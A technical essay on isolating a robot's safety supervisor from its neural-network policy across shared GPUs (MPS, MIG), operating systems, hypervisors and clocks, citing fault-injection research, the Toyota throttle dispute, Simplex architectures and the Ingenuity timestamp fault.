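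6. Once both programs have exited, the server creates a new context and accepts clients again.

*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps inside the driver and firmware, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes the server's behaviour. The crowded aisle is a hypothetical example of how one scene can raise q, the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor. In this example, the robot loses its check for people because there are so many objects around it.

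After step 4 the supervisor's process is still running on the ordinary processor, and what it does next depends on how its programmers handled errors. A safe supervisor treats any GPU error as a blocked path and withholds permission. A carelessly written one might start each check with an empty list of people, use the GPU to fill it, and fail to check for errors. The list then stays empty, as it would if the aisle were empty, and the supervisor grants permission when it should have withheld it.

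A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault* (2025), includes a log of the sequence on a Thor module. It is one user's report, based on two small test programs rather than a robot. In the log, the fault occurs at 56.430 seconds past the minute, and the server marks both programs for removal within the same millisecond. The second program disconnects at 56.737 seconds. No replacement could have connected for about 0.3 s, during which the warehouse robot would travel 46 cm.

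NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the problem until the user sent a program that deliberately writes to an invalid address. They then replied that the error was expected, because MPS did not isolate errors at all. NVIDIA's manual mentions "a limited form of error containment", but this applies only to other GPUs in the same computer, not to two programs sharing one GPU.

Both test programs exited promptly. If a policy ignored the error and kept running, the supervisor could not reconnect until the policy exited, so the robot needs something that ends both processes after a fault.

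NVIDIA warns that if the policy hangs and the operating system kills it in the middle of its GPU work, the MPS server and its other clients may hang, fail or return corrupted results. MPS has a command that removes a client safely, but NVIDIA does not support it on Tegra, the chip family in its Jetson modules.

### Nineteen fault scenarios

An illegal memory access is only one of the faults that can spread this way. Liu and colleagues traced 19 scenarios through NVIDIA's partly open-source driver and confirmed the results on four workstation and data-centre GPUs: the RTX A6000, L40, A100 and H100. They did not test a Jetson module, though the forum log suggests the basic behaviour is the same on Thor.

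| Kind of fault | Scenarios | Programs could trigger | Spread to other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory faults, such as access outside an allocation | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Execution faults, such as an illegal instruction | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers could therefore trigger 14 of the 19, two of them only through the driver's debugging interface. Twelve of the 14 shut down the other clients. The two that did not came from the copy engine, a separate unit that moves data between memories. Each client has its own time-slice group on that engine, so the firmware shuts down only the client at fault.

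Liu and colleagues then changed about 1,000 lines of the driver to contain the memory faults. Their version intercepts the fault before it reaches the firmware and redirects the illegal access to a dummy memory page, so that the GPU treats the fault as resolved. It pauses all the clients' work during this process, removes the faulty client and lets the others continue. In their tests, the second client survived all seven of the memory faults that would otherwise have killed it.

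The length of that pause matters for a robot. In the researchers' tests, completely removing the faulty program took between 98 ms and just over a second from the time of the fault, with the longest times in tests that had up to eight faulty clients. In one test, the throughput curve of the surviving program, a language model, showed no visible drop, but a pause of a tenth of a second could easily be too short to see on the curve and would still be long enough to trip the warehouse robot's 100 ms watchdog. The method also depends on the command for removing clients, which NVIDIA doesn't support on Tegra, so engineers could not simply install it on a Jetson module.

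Execution faults are harder to contain because the GPU does not report which queue caused them and closed-source firmware handles them. The researchers settled for fast recovery instead of containment. They kept a standby process outside MPS, with access to the same data in GPU memory. When an illegal instruction crashed a language model on the A6000, the standby took over after 355 ms.

At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot travels about 0.53 m in that time. On a stop-on-command robot, nothing would monitor the aisle over that distance. On a run-on-permission robot, the watchdog would expire before the recovery finished, so the fast recovery would only shorten the interruption.

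Recovery time depends on the program and on the standby. ResNet50, an image classifier and therefore more like a network that detects people, took 135 ms to recover on an H100. Without a standby, a cold restart took 2.6 s, enough for the robot to travel 3.9 m. Initialising the program took nearly all of that time, so a smaller network would not restart much faster.

Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 2.1 million hours of H100 operation, in which memory faults made up 94 per cent of the reported faults. The study covered data centres with stable power and cooling, where many users run all kinds of software. A robot runs the same few programs every day, but on a module that vibrates and heats up. Its mix of faults may be quite different, so the 94 per cent figure is a poor basis for estimating q.

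### Driver r610 and MIG on robot modules

NVIDIA has since added some isolation of its own. Starting with driver r610, MPS can contain certain faults if each client has a static partition, a fixed set of SMs that no other client may use. When an SM has an error, the driver can then stop the client that owns it and leave the others running. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* calls this "a partial isolation" and does not guarantee that it covers every fault. It describes the feature as covering faults that SMs trigger, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers illegal memory accesses, since these begin in an SM but are detected by the memory management unit.

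It is also unclear whether robot modules can use static partitions yet. NVIDIA's manual gives a partition size for integrated GPUs, the kind in Jetson modules, so the company evidently intends the feature to work there. But in the forum posts *Jetson Thor MIG support* and *NVIDIA GPU in Kubernetes (MicroK8s) on Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor*, two Thor owners list driver 595.78, which is older than r610, and CUDA 13.2, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing. NVIDIA says the later JetPack 7.2.2 contains CUDA 13.2.2, which suggests but does not prove that its driver is from the same generation. *STATIC PARTITIONING FAILED WITH NVIDIA MPS ON JETSON ORIN NANO* reports that MPS did not recognise the option for static partitions on that older module. Until an engineer has triggered faults on the actual module and seen the supervisor survive, it is safest to assume that any fatal fault under MPS will stop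 both programs.

MIG should separate the two programs more thoroughly, and NVIDIA promises "hardware-level isolation" in its Jetson guide, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*. But in *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a Thor owner using JetPack 7.2 describes starting a language model on the large partition and then a small test program on the other. The test program hung while setting up its context, in one case for more than 15 minutes. Starting them in the reverse order worked. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the hang with a different program on the large partition, and the thread does not identify the cause.

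If the report is right, the order matters for a supervisor, which could run well on the small partition for weeks, crash once, and then be unable to restart because the policy was already running on another partition. The user also found that killing the hung program left the small partition unusable until they deleted and recreated it.

The user also found a problem that is perhaps more dangerous. After they switched MIG off, they could not switch it back on without rebooting the module, and programs that expected a partition fell back to the CPU without warning. A supervisor running this way would still produce correct answers, but far too slowly. It should therefore check at startup that it has the partition it was designed for, and refuse permission if it does not.

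### Device faults and resets

Some faults disable the entire GPU. Liu and colleagues give thermal faults and uncorrectable hardware errors as examples. They exclude these faults from their work because only a full reset of the device clears them, and they do not estimate how often the faults occur.

A reset erases the state of every program on the GPU. Separate contexts, MPS clients and MIG partitions are all lost, since they are divisions of a device that has stopped working. A standby process on the same GPU is lost as well.

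On a robot module, recovering from a GPU fault can also stop programs that don't use the GPU. When the Thor owner tried to reset only the GPU, the command returned a message that the integrated GPU did not support this, and only rebooting the whole module helped. A reboot ends every program on the CPU, including any part of the supervisor that never used the GPU. The robot then depends on hardware outside the module, such as the external watchdog, to brake it and keep it still.

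### Late answers

When two programs compete for the GPU, the supervisor may still produce the right answer, but too late. The GPU reports no error when this happens, whereas a fatal fault produces an error message.

One reason, as Xing and colleagues point out, is that an application cannot interrupt a running kernel. The GPU can switch to another context when a time slice ends, but MPS clients share a context. If the policy's kernels fill the SMs, the supervisor's next kernel has to wait until some of their work is finished. Xing and colleagues consider such waits tolerable for most AI services, and say that a language model with eight billion parameters can complete its kernels in 10 ms. The warehouse robot travels only 1.5 cm in that time, but the supervisor's network runs many kernels one after another, and each may have to wait. Twenty waits of 2 ms would delay a check by 40 ms.

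A designer might try to prevent this by limiting the policy to a percentage of the GPU. MPS offers such limits, but NVIDIA states that they don't reserve resources for any program. Bakita and Anderson demonstrated the consequence on a Titan V, a desktop GPU, by briefly running three programs together, each with a limit of 50 per cent. When one program finished, the other two stayed on the same half of the GPU while the other half sat idle. Neither could move to the free SMs because both had already reached their limits.

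The researchers' tool, nvtaskset, assigns each program to particular SMs and can change the assignment while the program runs. With the same assignment method, one of the crowded programs finished a quarter of a second sooner. But the tool relies on MPS to run the programs together, so it improves their timing and does not stop a fatal fault from spreading.

Priorities are even weaker. MPS has two priority levels for clients, normal and below normal, and NVIDIA describes CUDA priorities as "only a performance hint". In the forum thread *GPU Isolation and MPS*, a user with two Jetson Orin modules limited one program to 10 per cent and an identical one to 80 per cent, expecting the second to finish first, but it did not do so reliably. On another Orin, the larger share seemed to take effect only above 30 per cent. NVIDIA's staff could not get the user's script to run, and the thread closed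 without an explanation. This evidence is thin, but it shows why a designer should measure the effect of a priority setting before relying on it.

Even programs on separate SMs compete for memory bandwidth. A policy with three billion parameters of two bytes each has to read about 6 GB whenever it computes a movement from scratch. During that time, the supervisor's SMs may be idle while they wait for data. MIG on data-centre GPUs prevents this by giving each partition its own path to memory. On Thor, according to the owner who tested MIG there, both partitions and the CPU share the same memory. Xing and colleagues list memory bandwidth among the resources that are hard to isolate when programs run side by side.

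Bakita and Anderson cite earlier work in which two programs on the same SM ran up to 100 times slower. That is a worst case, and a poor guide to how much a typical policy slows a typical supervisor on a Jetson module. The designer has to measure the slowdown on the robot's own hardware by timing the supervisor alone and then alongside the busiest policy. The comparison should use the longest times instead of the averages, because a supervisor that usually takes 15 ms but takes 150 ms once an hour would still average close to 15 ms.

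Heat makes such measurements less dependable. A processor that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, so a check that takes 20 ms at full speed takes 33 ms at 60 per cent, which uses up all the time between two images. Running the policy may have produced the heat, and partitioning the SMs does not keep their temperatures separate. A ten-minute test in a cool laboratory may never make the processor hot enough to slow down, but a shift in a hot warehouse might.

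The input can also change how long the work takes. A policy that reasons in words before it moves may occupy the GPU much longer in a confusing scene than in a simple one. Xing and colleagues note that even identical inputs can lead a language model to generate outputs of different lengths. People can also deliberately craft inputs that lengthen a network's computation, and a sign or a spoken instruction might be enough to deliver one. The usual protection is a fixed limit on computation per movement. A policy that reaches the limit has to stop computing, and the robot slows down.

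### Moving the supervisor off the GPU

The table compares what happens to the supervisor under each arrangement. Its last column assumes a device with its own memory and cooling.

| Event | Time slices | MPS | MIG on Thor | Separate device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy makes an illegal memory access | Survives | Stops | Should survive | Survives |
| The policy's kernels fill their SMs | Waits its turn | May be late | On time | On time |
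| The policy saturates the memory | May be late | May be late | May be late | On time |
| The GPU overheats and slows down | May be late | May be late | May be late | On time |
| The GPU needs a full reset | Stops | Stops | Stops | Survives |

Time slices are a better starting point than MPS for a supervisor that has to share a GPU. They waste some of the GPU's capacity, but a programming error in the policy does not terminate the supervisor, and the designer can estimate the delay if the number of competing contexts is known. MIG may become the better choice on Thor once it is out of preview. No way of dividing a single GPU helps with the last two rows of the table.

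A second GPU would help, and some robot computers have room for one. NVIDIA lists some IGX Thor models with a separate graphics card in addition to the integrated GPU. The supervisor would need that card to itself, because under MPS a fatal fault on one GPU also affects every GPU that shares a client program with it. A policy that used the card for even a few calculations could therefore crash the supervisor there too.

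The cheaper solution is to split the supervisor. The geometric check runs on its own processor and makes the final decision on whether the robot can move. The network that recognises people stays on the shared GPU, where it can request a lower speed or more clearance but cannot override a stop. If the GPU fails, the robot can no longer take extra care around people, so the geometric check must slow or stop it.

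A check that runs on the module's own processor survives a fatal GPU fault, but it still shares an operating system with the policy.

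## Sharing a processor and an operating system

Suppose the geometric check runs on the module's ordinary processor as a Linux program, alongside the policy's software, the camera drivers and the route planner. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, assigns programs to processor cores, allocates memory and passes data to and from devices.

Linux runs each program as a process with its own memory addresses. If the policy writes to an address outside its own memory, the kernel ends the policy and the supervisor keeps running, whereas under MPS on the GPU the same mistake would stop both. However, process separation protects only the contents of the supervisor's memory. The supervisor also needs processor time, free memory, working drivers and incoming messages, and the policy can deprive it of any of them.

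### How a policy can disable the supervisor

NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides on embedded computers, lists ways one piece of code can stop the rest of a system, such as using up memory, hogging the processor, taking a resource without releasing it, or crashing the operating system. An ordinary bug in the policy can cause most of these.

The policy might leak memory by repeatedly requesting it and never returning it. When the module runs out, Linux kills a process. It tends to choose a large one, so the policy is more likely to be killed than the supervisor, and an engineer can explicitly exempt the supervisor. The period before the kill may be more dangerous, because the kernel first tries to free memory by discarding program code that it can read back from disk, and the supervisor may have to wait for its own code to reload. Engineers can prevent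 this by locking the supervisor's memory in place and capping the policy's memory use.

By default, Linux divides processor time among all the programs that are ready to run, so a policy with many busy threads can make the supervisor late. Real-time scheduling helps by letting an engineer give the supervisor a higher priority than ordinary programs, or reserve 10 ms of processor time for it in every 33 ms. The reservation is more robust, because priority alone won't protect the supervisor if someone gives the policy's control loop a higher priority and that loop fails to end.

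Giving the supervisor its own processor core doesn't guarantee its speed, because all the cores share the path to memory. Bak (2013), in *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems*, calls unpredictable interference at shared memory the primary problem with off-the-shelf components in real-time systems. This interference comes from other cores and peripheral devices. As with the GPU, the designer has to measure how long the check takes while the policy and the cameras are at their busiest.

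Locks cause a different kind of delay. A lock lets only one program at a time use something, such as a buffer that holds the latest image. If the policy takes the lock and then hangs, the supervisor waits for as long as the policy hangs. The supervisor may also wait when nothing has hung. Suppose the policy has a low priority and holds the lock, and a speech program of medium priority keeps the policy from running. The supervisor then waits for the speech program, despite having the highest priority. Real-time systems can solve this by raising the policy to the supervisor's priority until it releases the lock. That does not help if the policy never releases the lock, so the safest design has no lock that both programs use.

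Process separation and scheduling do not protect the supervisor from driver faults. Most Linux drivers run inside the kernel with full access to the machine, so a bug in the GPU or camera driver can overwrite the supervisor's memory or crash the kernel, which stops every process. A driver can also switch off interrupts on a core and fail to switch them on again. The kernel uses these signals to take the core back from a running program, so without them priorities and reservations have no effect on that core. Even correct policy code may trigger these bugs by making an unusual sequence of driver calls.

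A supervisor can also fail while the kernel works normally. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS or its successor, ROS 2), which despite its name is middleware, software that carries messages between programs. ROS programs, called nodes, publish messages on named topics that other nodes subscribe to. If the node that publishes laser distances crashes, the supervisor receives no new distances. A carelessly written supervisor keeps using the last ones, treats the path as clear and still sends its heartbeat on time. Even a slow logging routine can make a node fall behind if it handles messages one at a time.

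A hypervisor protects against more of these faults than the other two measures do. It is software that divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, beneath those operating systems. The table's entries for it apply when it assigns fixed cores and memory to the supervisor and to the policy.

| Fault on the policy's side | Separate processes | Real-time scheduling | Type-1 hypervisor |
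|---|---|---|---|
| Write to an invalid address | Helps | No help | Helps |
| Exhausted memory | Helps only with memory limits | No help | Helps |
| Starved scheduling | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Blocked lock | No help | Helps only if the holder still runs | Helps if no lock crosses the boundary |
| Driver fault or kernel crash | No help | No help | Helps if the faulty device belongs to the policy's side |
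| Failed ROS 2 node | No help | No help | Helps if each side has its own nodes |
| Fault in the processor itself | No help | No help | No help |

With a run-on-permission design and an external watchdog, a kernel crash only stops the robot. The failed ROS 2 node is more dangerous, even though much less of the system has failed, because the supervisor keeps granting permission to run.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle computer

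The best-known dispute over such a failure began in the 2000s, when drivers of Toyota vehicles reported sudden acceleration. The US road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers studied the Camry's electronic throttle, including its source code, and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings. They added that this did not prove that none existed.

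In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that killed one woman and injured another. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist who had reviewed the source code, testified for the plaintiffs that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop one task of the throttle computer's operating system. This task, called Task X in court, calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the fail-safes that should have caught a wrong angle. Stopping it would therefore have disabled throttle control and much of its supervision at the same time.

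Barr also testified that the watchdog would not have detected this, because a timer interrupt kept resetting it whether or not the tasks were running. Sending the supervisor's heartbeat from a separate timer task is the same mistake. A second chip monitored the main processor, but Barr said its relevant check depended on a change in the brake pedal's position, so a driver who was already braking might have had to release the pedal to trigger the check.

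Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. The jury found against the company and awarded three million dollars in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Nobody produced physical proof that Task X had stopped running in that car, and a flipped bit in working memory would normally leave no trace after a restart.

The two investigations conflict less than they seem to, because NASA looked for a fault that would explain the reports, while Barr described a weakness that could make a fault dangerous. They did disagree about whether the processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, which affects how likely such a fault was. Barr testified that NASA had wrongly believed it could. The cause of the crash remains unproven, but a designer can still avoid the arrangement Barr described by putting a function and its fail-safes in separate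 tasks.

### The System-Level Simplex Architecture

Moving the fail-safes to another task on the same processor would still leave them dependent on the operating system. The early Simplex designs had this weakness because they ran the untrusted controller, the fallback controller and the monitor as applications on one computer. Engineers could prove that the fallback controller would recover the machine from any state the monitor allowed. But as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, this guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller run in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either one, the machine is no longer safe.

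*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) extended this objection to application-level fault tolerance in general. A formally verified application can still fail because of an error in the real-time operating system, the middleware or the microprocessor. Proving more about the application does not prevent such failures, because the proofs assume that these layers work correctly.

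*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a solution that divides the system between two pieces of hardware. The untrusted controller stays on the microprocessor, while the monitor and the fallback controller move to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The decision logic becomes a circuit, so it doesn't need an operating system to schedule it. On the warehouse robot, an FPGA could read the laser scanner, compare the distances with the braking distance and enable or disable the drives, even if Linux had crashed.

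Because a circuit can also contain design errors, Bak and colleagues described the system in AADL, a language for system architectures, and used software to check the description and generate the code for the hardware. In his master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), Bak applied the architecture in an industrial case study. He used model checking, which searches a model's possible states for rule violations, to help create and verify the decision logic.

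Bak and colleagues applied the architecture to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. They injected faults into the pendulum's software controller and operating system, and the design was robust to both. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device.

The pendulum is a demanding test because it has no safe state without power. A supervisor that could only cut the power would let it fall, so the FPGA has to take over and keep balancing it. The system must therefore be fail-operational, meaning able to keep performing a safety function after a fault. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* notes that System-Level Simplex achieves this by degradation, giving up some performance while keeping the functions that safety requires.

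The FPGA runs none of the software that might crash. This is a better reason to trust the design than fault-injection tests, which cannot cover every possible crash of an operating system. However, the safety logic must be simple enough to build and verify as a circuit. A switching rule for a pendulum or a comparison of distances is simple enough, but a large neural network that recognises people is not.

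*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* belongs to a line of work that avoids the extra hardware. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes a design that runs on a single off-the-shelf processor and recovers from faults by restarting the whole system. A formally verified base controller must keep the machine in states from which it can survive a restart. The researchers injected faults into prototypes that controlled an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom.

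Such a design depends on a fast restart. If the warehouse robot's module takes 20 seconds to restart, the robot can travel 30 m at full speed in that time, so it still needs its external watchdog.

### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues keep both sides on one chip with CLARE, a type-1 hypervisor that gives each side its own cores, memory and devices. CLARE also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each side, which addresses the interference that Bak described. Three of the seven researchers own shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, and two of those three sit on its board.

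For the pendulum, the policy's side ran Linux on three cores with 2 GB of memory. The safe side ran a small real-time operating system on one core with 256 MB. Its monitor ran every 2 ms and its control task every 4 ms. Linux had no direct access to the motor or the sensors. The safe side sent it the pendulum's state and read the neural network's output from a buffer that always held the newest value. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which stabilized it.

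The rover needed more software on the safe side. Each side had two cores and ran Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, with its own instance of ROS 2. The safe side controlled the laser scanner and the motors, while the policy's side had the camera and the internet connection. They exchanged data through two one-way buffers, so neither could write to the other's sending buffer. More than 99 per cent of 10,000 round trips with a 64-byte message took 10 microseconds or less, which is negligible in a 100 ms cycle.

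The researchers tested the rover's speed limits by commanding it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. In normal runs, the neural network could command at most 1 m/s, so the limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s never slowed the rover. They took effect only in the wall test and the run with doubled speed commands.

These experiments test the switching rules much more than the isolation. The researchers did not crash the policy's Linux, exhaust its memory or trigger a driver fault in any of the reported runs. They doubled the speed commands through a channel they had built for the purpose, and they acknowledge that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The claim that the safe side would survive a kernel crash on the other side therefore rests on the design of CLARE. This is plausible because type-1 hypervisors have much less code than Linux and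 so fewer places for bugs, but deliberately crashing the kernel would be an easy way to test it.

Both sides still share the chip, its power supply and the hypervisor, so a fault in any of these can stop both. The rover also runs Ubuntu on both sides, so a kernel bug that appears after a certain number of days of continuous operation could crash both copies on the same day, even though neither can access the other's memory. The pendulum is better protected against this because its two sides run different operating systems.

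The experiments also did not use a GPU. Both neural networks were small enough to run on the CPU, and the researchers plan to move larger ones to an FPGA. The warehouse robot's designers would have to assign the GPU to the policy's operating system. If the supervisor's network for recognising people also used that GPU, it would again depend on the policy's operating system, even if the hypervisor isolated the rest of the supervisor.

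### Size, weight and power

Nesti and colleagues decided against using two separate computers because that requires redundant resources and hardware, which they consider unsuitable for autonomous systems with strict limits on size, weight and power. This is a serious argument for a small drone, because extra weight shortens its flight.

For the warehouse robot it is much weaker. A separate supervisor does not have to match the policy's computer. The pendulum's safe side needed only one core and 256 MB, a load that a small board could carry, and a geometric check needs no GPU. Next to the motors of a machine that carries goods at 1.5 m/s, such a board would use very little power. (The rover's safe side would need a stronger one, because it took two cores to run Linux, ROS 2 and the safety tasks.)

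A hypervisor also has drawbacks. On the rover, the safe side took half of the processor cores from the policy. The researchers had to divide the Ethernet and USB ports between the two sides, which complicated testing and debugging, and they needed several attempts to get ROS 2 messages across the boundary reliably. They have not yet measured how much extra power the hypervisor uses, so they have no figure to support the power argument for their own design.

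A hypervisor is still a large improvement over running the supervisor and the policy as two processes on one Linux system. It is probably the best choice if the robot has no room for a second computer, provided that a watchdog outside the chip can stop the motors.

### Safe-ROS

A supervisor that looks independent in an architecture diagram can still depend on the policy's software at run time. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built an inspection robot for nuclear sites on the same model of rover that Nesti and colleagues used. One system navigates with ordinary ROS packages, and a second, the safety system, enforces a single rule: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

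The safety system is a short program, called the agent, written in a language made for formal verification. The researchers used a model checker to show that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a second program, the interceptor, replaces every speed command with zero after a stop request. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped each time they moved an obstacle into its path.

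The researchers say the two systems should be independent and segregated, ideally on different computers with redundant sensors. But for this proof of concept, they ran both on the same hardware, with some ROS packages shared between them. The table shows each step of a stop, from the sensor to the motors. Its last column is inferred from the design, on the assumption that the part fails without an error message.

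| Part | Where it ran | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of laser data into distances | ROS, shared by both systems | The agent no longer sees new obstacles |
| Safety agent | Java, outside ROS | Nobody requests a stop |
| Bridge from Java to ROS | Between the two | The stop request does not arrive |
| Interceptor | Python, as a ROS node | No new speed commands reach the motors |

The first three failures leave the robot moving because the interceptor uses a stop-on-command design, in which it forwards the navigation system's commands unless it receives a stop request. The proofs still hold in these cases because they cover only how the interceptor handles a request it receives, not whether the request arrives.

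The verified property requires only that the robot "eventually" stop. The model checker that the researchers used cannot express deadlines, so a stop that comes a minute late would satisfy the property. The warehouse robot travels 5 cm in 33 ms. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the operating system and container software that both systems run on lack safety certification.

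The agent provides some diversity because its language and logic differ from the navigation software's, so the same programming error is unlikely to affect both. The quickest improvement would be to reverse the interceptor's default, so that it forwards commands only while the agent keeps renewing its permission. A failure in any of the first three parts would then stop the robot, but an external device would still have to monitor the interceptor and its computer.

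### An intruder on the shared computer

An intruder can cause these failures deliberately. Someone who controls the kernel controls every process running on it, including the supervisor. They can stop the supervisor, feed it false distances or replace its result, all while keeping its heartbeat regular. Even a question-and-answer watchdog offers little protection, because the intruder's software can calculate the answers too. The probability argument for two layers also fails, because the intruder can make q, the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor, as high as they want.

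Mohan and colleagues took up this problem after the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and made motors run outside their safe range. The worm also hid its changes, so the operators' displays showed normal operation, which illustrates why a compromised computer can't be relied on to report its own condition.

S3A, the Secure System Simplex Architecture, builds on System-Level Simplex. The separate FPGA still monitors the physical machine and can hand control to the fallback controller, but it also measures from outside how long the control program takes to run. A simple control program takes nearly the same time in every cycle, so additional code causes a detectable deviation. On an inverted pendulum, the prototype detected intrusions that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. If an intruder avoids detection and gains full administrative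 rights on the main computer, the FPGA can still keep the pendulum safe, because those rights do not extend to it.

The timing check would not work for the warehouse robot's policy. Mohan and colleagues assume periodic tasks without complex control flow or loops of unknown length. The running time of a large neural network on a shared GPU can vary by milliseconds, thousands of times more than the deviation that S3A detected. Monitoring the physical machine does still work, since a speed limit near obstacles applies to any policy, whether or not it is compromised.

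This protection depends on keeping the intruder out of the separate hardware. Mohan and colleagues assume that only authorised engineers can access it, and that they update the system rarely and never remotely. A warehouse operator with hundreds of robots will probably want to update them over the network. If the policy's computer can install software on the safety device, an intruder who controls that computer can tamper with the device too. If the device also gets its distance readings from the compromised computer, it can only check what the intruder chooses to send. The device therefore needs its own connection to a sensor, and software that the main computer cannot change.

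## Sharing a clock

The geometric check could move to its own processor and still take its timing from the policy's computer. Engineers use "clock" to mean two things. One is the oscillator, often a quartz crystal, whose regular ticks drive a chip's circuits and advance its timers. The other is the time of day, which a computer keeps in software and uses to stamp messages. An oscillator fault changes how long a timeout lasts, while a wrong time of day changes how old a message appears.

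### A watchdog on the processor's oscillator

A timer counts ticks, not seconds. Its designer converts the intended time T₀ into a number of ticks at the oscillator's nominal frequency f₀. If the oscillator actually runs at frequency f, the timeout lasts

T = T₀ · f₀ / f

Suppose the module's oscillator also clocked the warehouse robot's watchdog, the timer that withdraws permission to move when heartbeats stop. If the oscillator ran at half frequency, the watchdog's 100 ms timeout would last 200 ms, and at 1.5 m/s the robot would travel an extra 0.15 m before the watchdog reacted. If the oscillator stopped, the supervisor and the watchdog would both stop, so the timeout would never expire and the permission would stay on. The drives, which have their own oscillators, would keep following the last speed command.

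A slow oscillator is harder to detect than a dead one because everything that depends on it slows down together. If the module normally triggers the camera every 33 ms and the oscillator drops to half its frequency, the images and heartbeats come every 66 ms. A watchdog on the same oscillator still counts 33 ms between them, so it raises no fault.

A watchdog with its own oscillator measures the true 66 ms but does not trip, because the windowed watchdog described earlier accepts heartbeats 20 to 100 ms apart. It would trip only if the module's frequency fell below a third of its proper value. Lowering the upper limit to 50 ms would catch the half-speed fault, but then a single lost heartbeat would also stop the robot. The designer can avoid this by also counting heartbeats over a whole second, since one lost heartbeat leaves 29 of the expected 30 and a half-speed oscillator leaves only 15.

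### Independent oscillators and clock monitors

IEC 61508 rates watchdogs by how many dangerous faults in a program's sequence a designer may claim they detect. According to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a watchdog with a separate time base is rated "low" without a time window and "medium" with one. Also checking the order of the program's steps raises the rating to "high". A watchdog that runs on the processor's own oscillator has no separate time base, so it meets neither the "low" nor the "medium" description.

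The separate oscillator can be on the same chip. STMicroelectronics' *STM32C5 series safety manual* (2026) covers a family of microcontrollers, small single-chip computers that could run a geometric check. The manual identifies the system clock as a potential source of dependent failures and describes several protections.

- A clock monitor detects that the external oscillator has stopped. It switches the chip to an internal oscillator and alerts the software.
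- An on-chip watchdog with its own oscillator resets the processor when the main clock slows down enough for the program to miss the watchdog's window.
- In a cross-measurement, the software compares a timer on the main clock with one on a second clock, such as the 32 kHz clock that keeps the date. This can reveal a wrong frequency even if the heartbeats stay within their window.
- The software regularly reads back the clock settings, since a flipped bit there could change the frequency although the oscillator itself is healthy.

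None of these is complete. STMicroelectronics rates the cross-measurement as only moderately effective against permanent faults and negligible against brief ones. It also advises against using the clock monitor in fail-operational designs, which must keep working after a fault, and notes that the hardware offers no way to test the monitor while the system runs. The warehouse robot can simply stop when the monitor raises an alert. It should stop promptly because, if the spare oscillator runs at a different frequency, every timeout changes until the software corrects for it.

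The on-chip watchdog also shares the chip's temperature and usually its power supply. An external watchdog has its own clock and supply, and Texas Instruments (2024) "highly recommends" one for its microcontrollers even though they have internal ones. Fitting a second crystal of the same type beside the first would leave a coupling factor, since a hard knock could break both. Analog Devices describes a watchdog chip that sets its periods with external capacitors instead. Such timing is less precise than a crystal's, but that hardly matters here, because a 100 ms timeout that runs 10 per cent long lets the robot travel only 1.5 cm further.

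### Message age and the time of day

A good watchdog also has to reject permissions based on old images, and for this it needs the age of each image:

age = present time − time stamp

Suppose the camera takes an image at 12:00:10.00 and the image gets stuck in a queue. A second later, the module's clock steps back by two seconds. When the image leaves the queue, the true time is 12:00:12.05 but the clock reads 12:00:10.05. Subtracting the capture time from the clock reading gives an age of 50 ms instead of 2.05 s, so the image passes a 100 ms limit although the robot has moved about 3 m since the camera took it.

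If the clock steps forward, fresh images look old and the robot stops unnecessarily. If the camera and the watchdog keep separate clocks, a forward step of the camera's clock is as dangerous as a backward step of the watchdog's, because either makes old images look fresh.

A flat backup battery can cause such a step. The robot may start with the wrong date and correct it minutes later, when it first reaches the warehouse's time server. The watchdog should treat any negative image age as a fault and withdraw permission, which catches many backward steps. For example, an image stamped just before a 2 s backward step and read 50 ms later has an impossible age of −1.95 s. If the watchdog checked only that the age was below 100 ms, it would accept this image.

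The best-documented robot case is the sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, in May 2021. About 54 seconds after take-off, the navigation camera's image pipeline lost one image, and according to NASA, all later images arrived with inaccurate time stamps. The navigation program kept correcting its estimates for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to oscillate. Fierce Electronics' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* reports that it tilted by up to 20 degrees. Universe Today's *Ingenuity's 6th Flight Didn't Go So Smoothly* explains that it landed safely partly because its designers had given the flight control a large stability margin.

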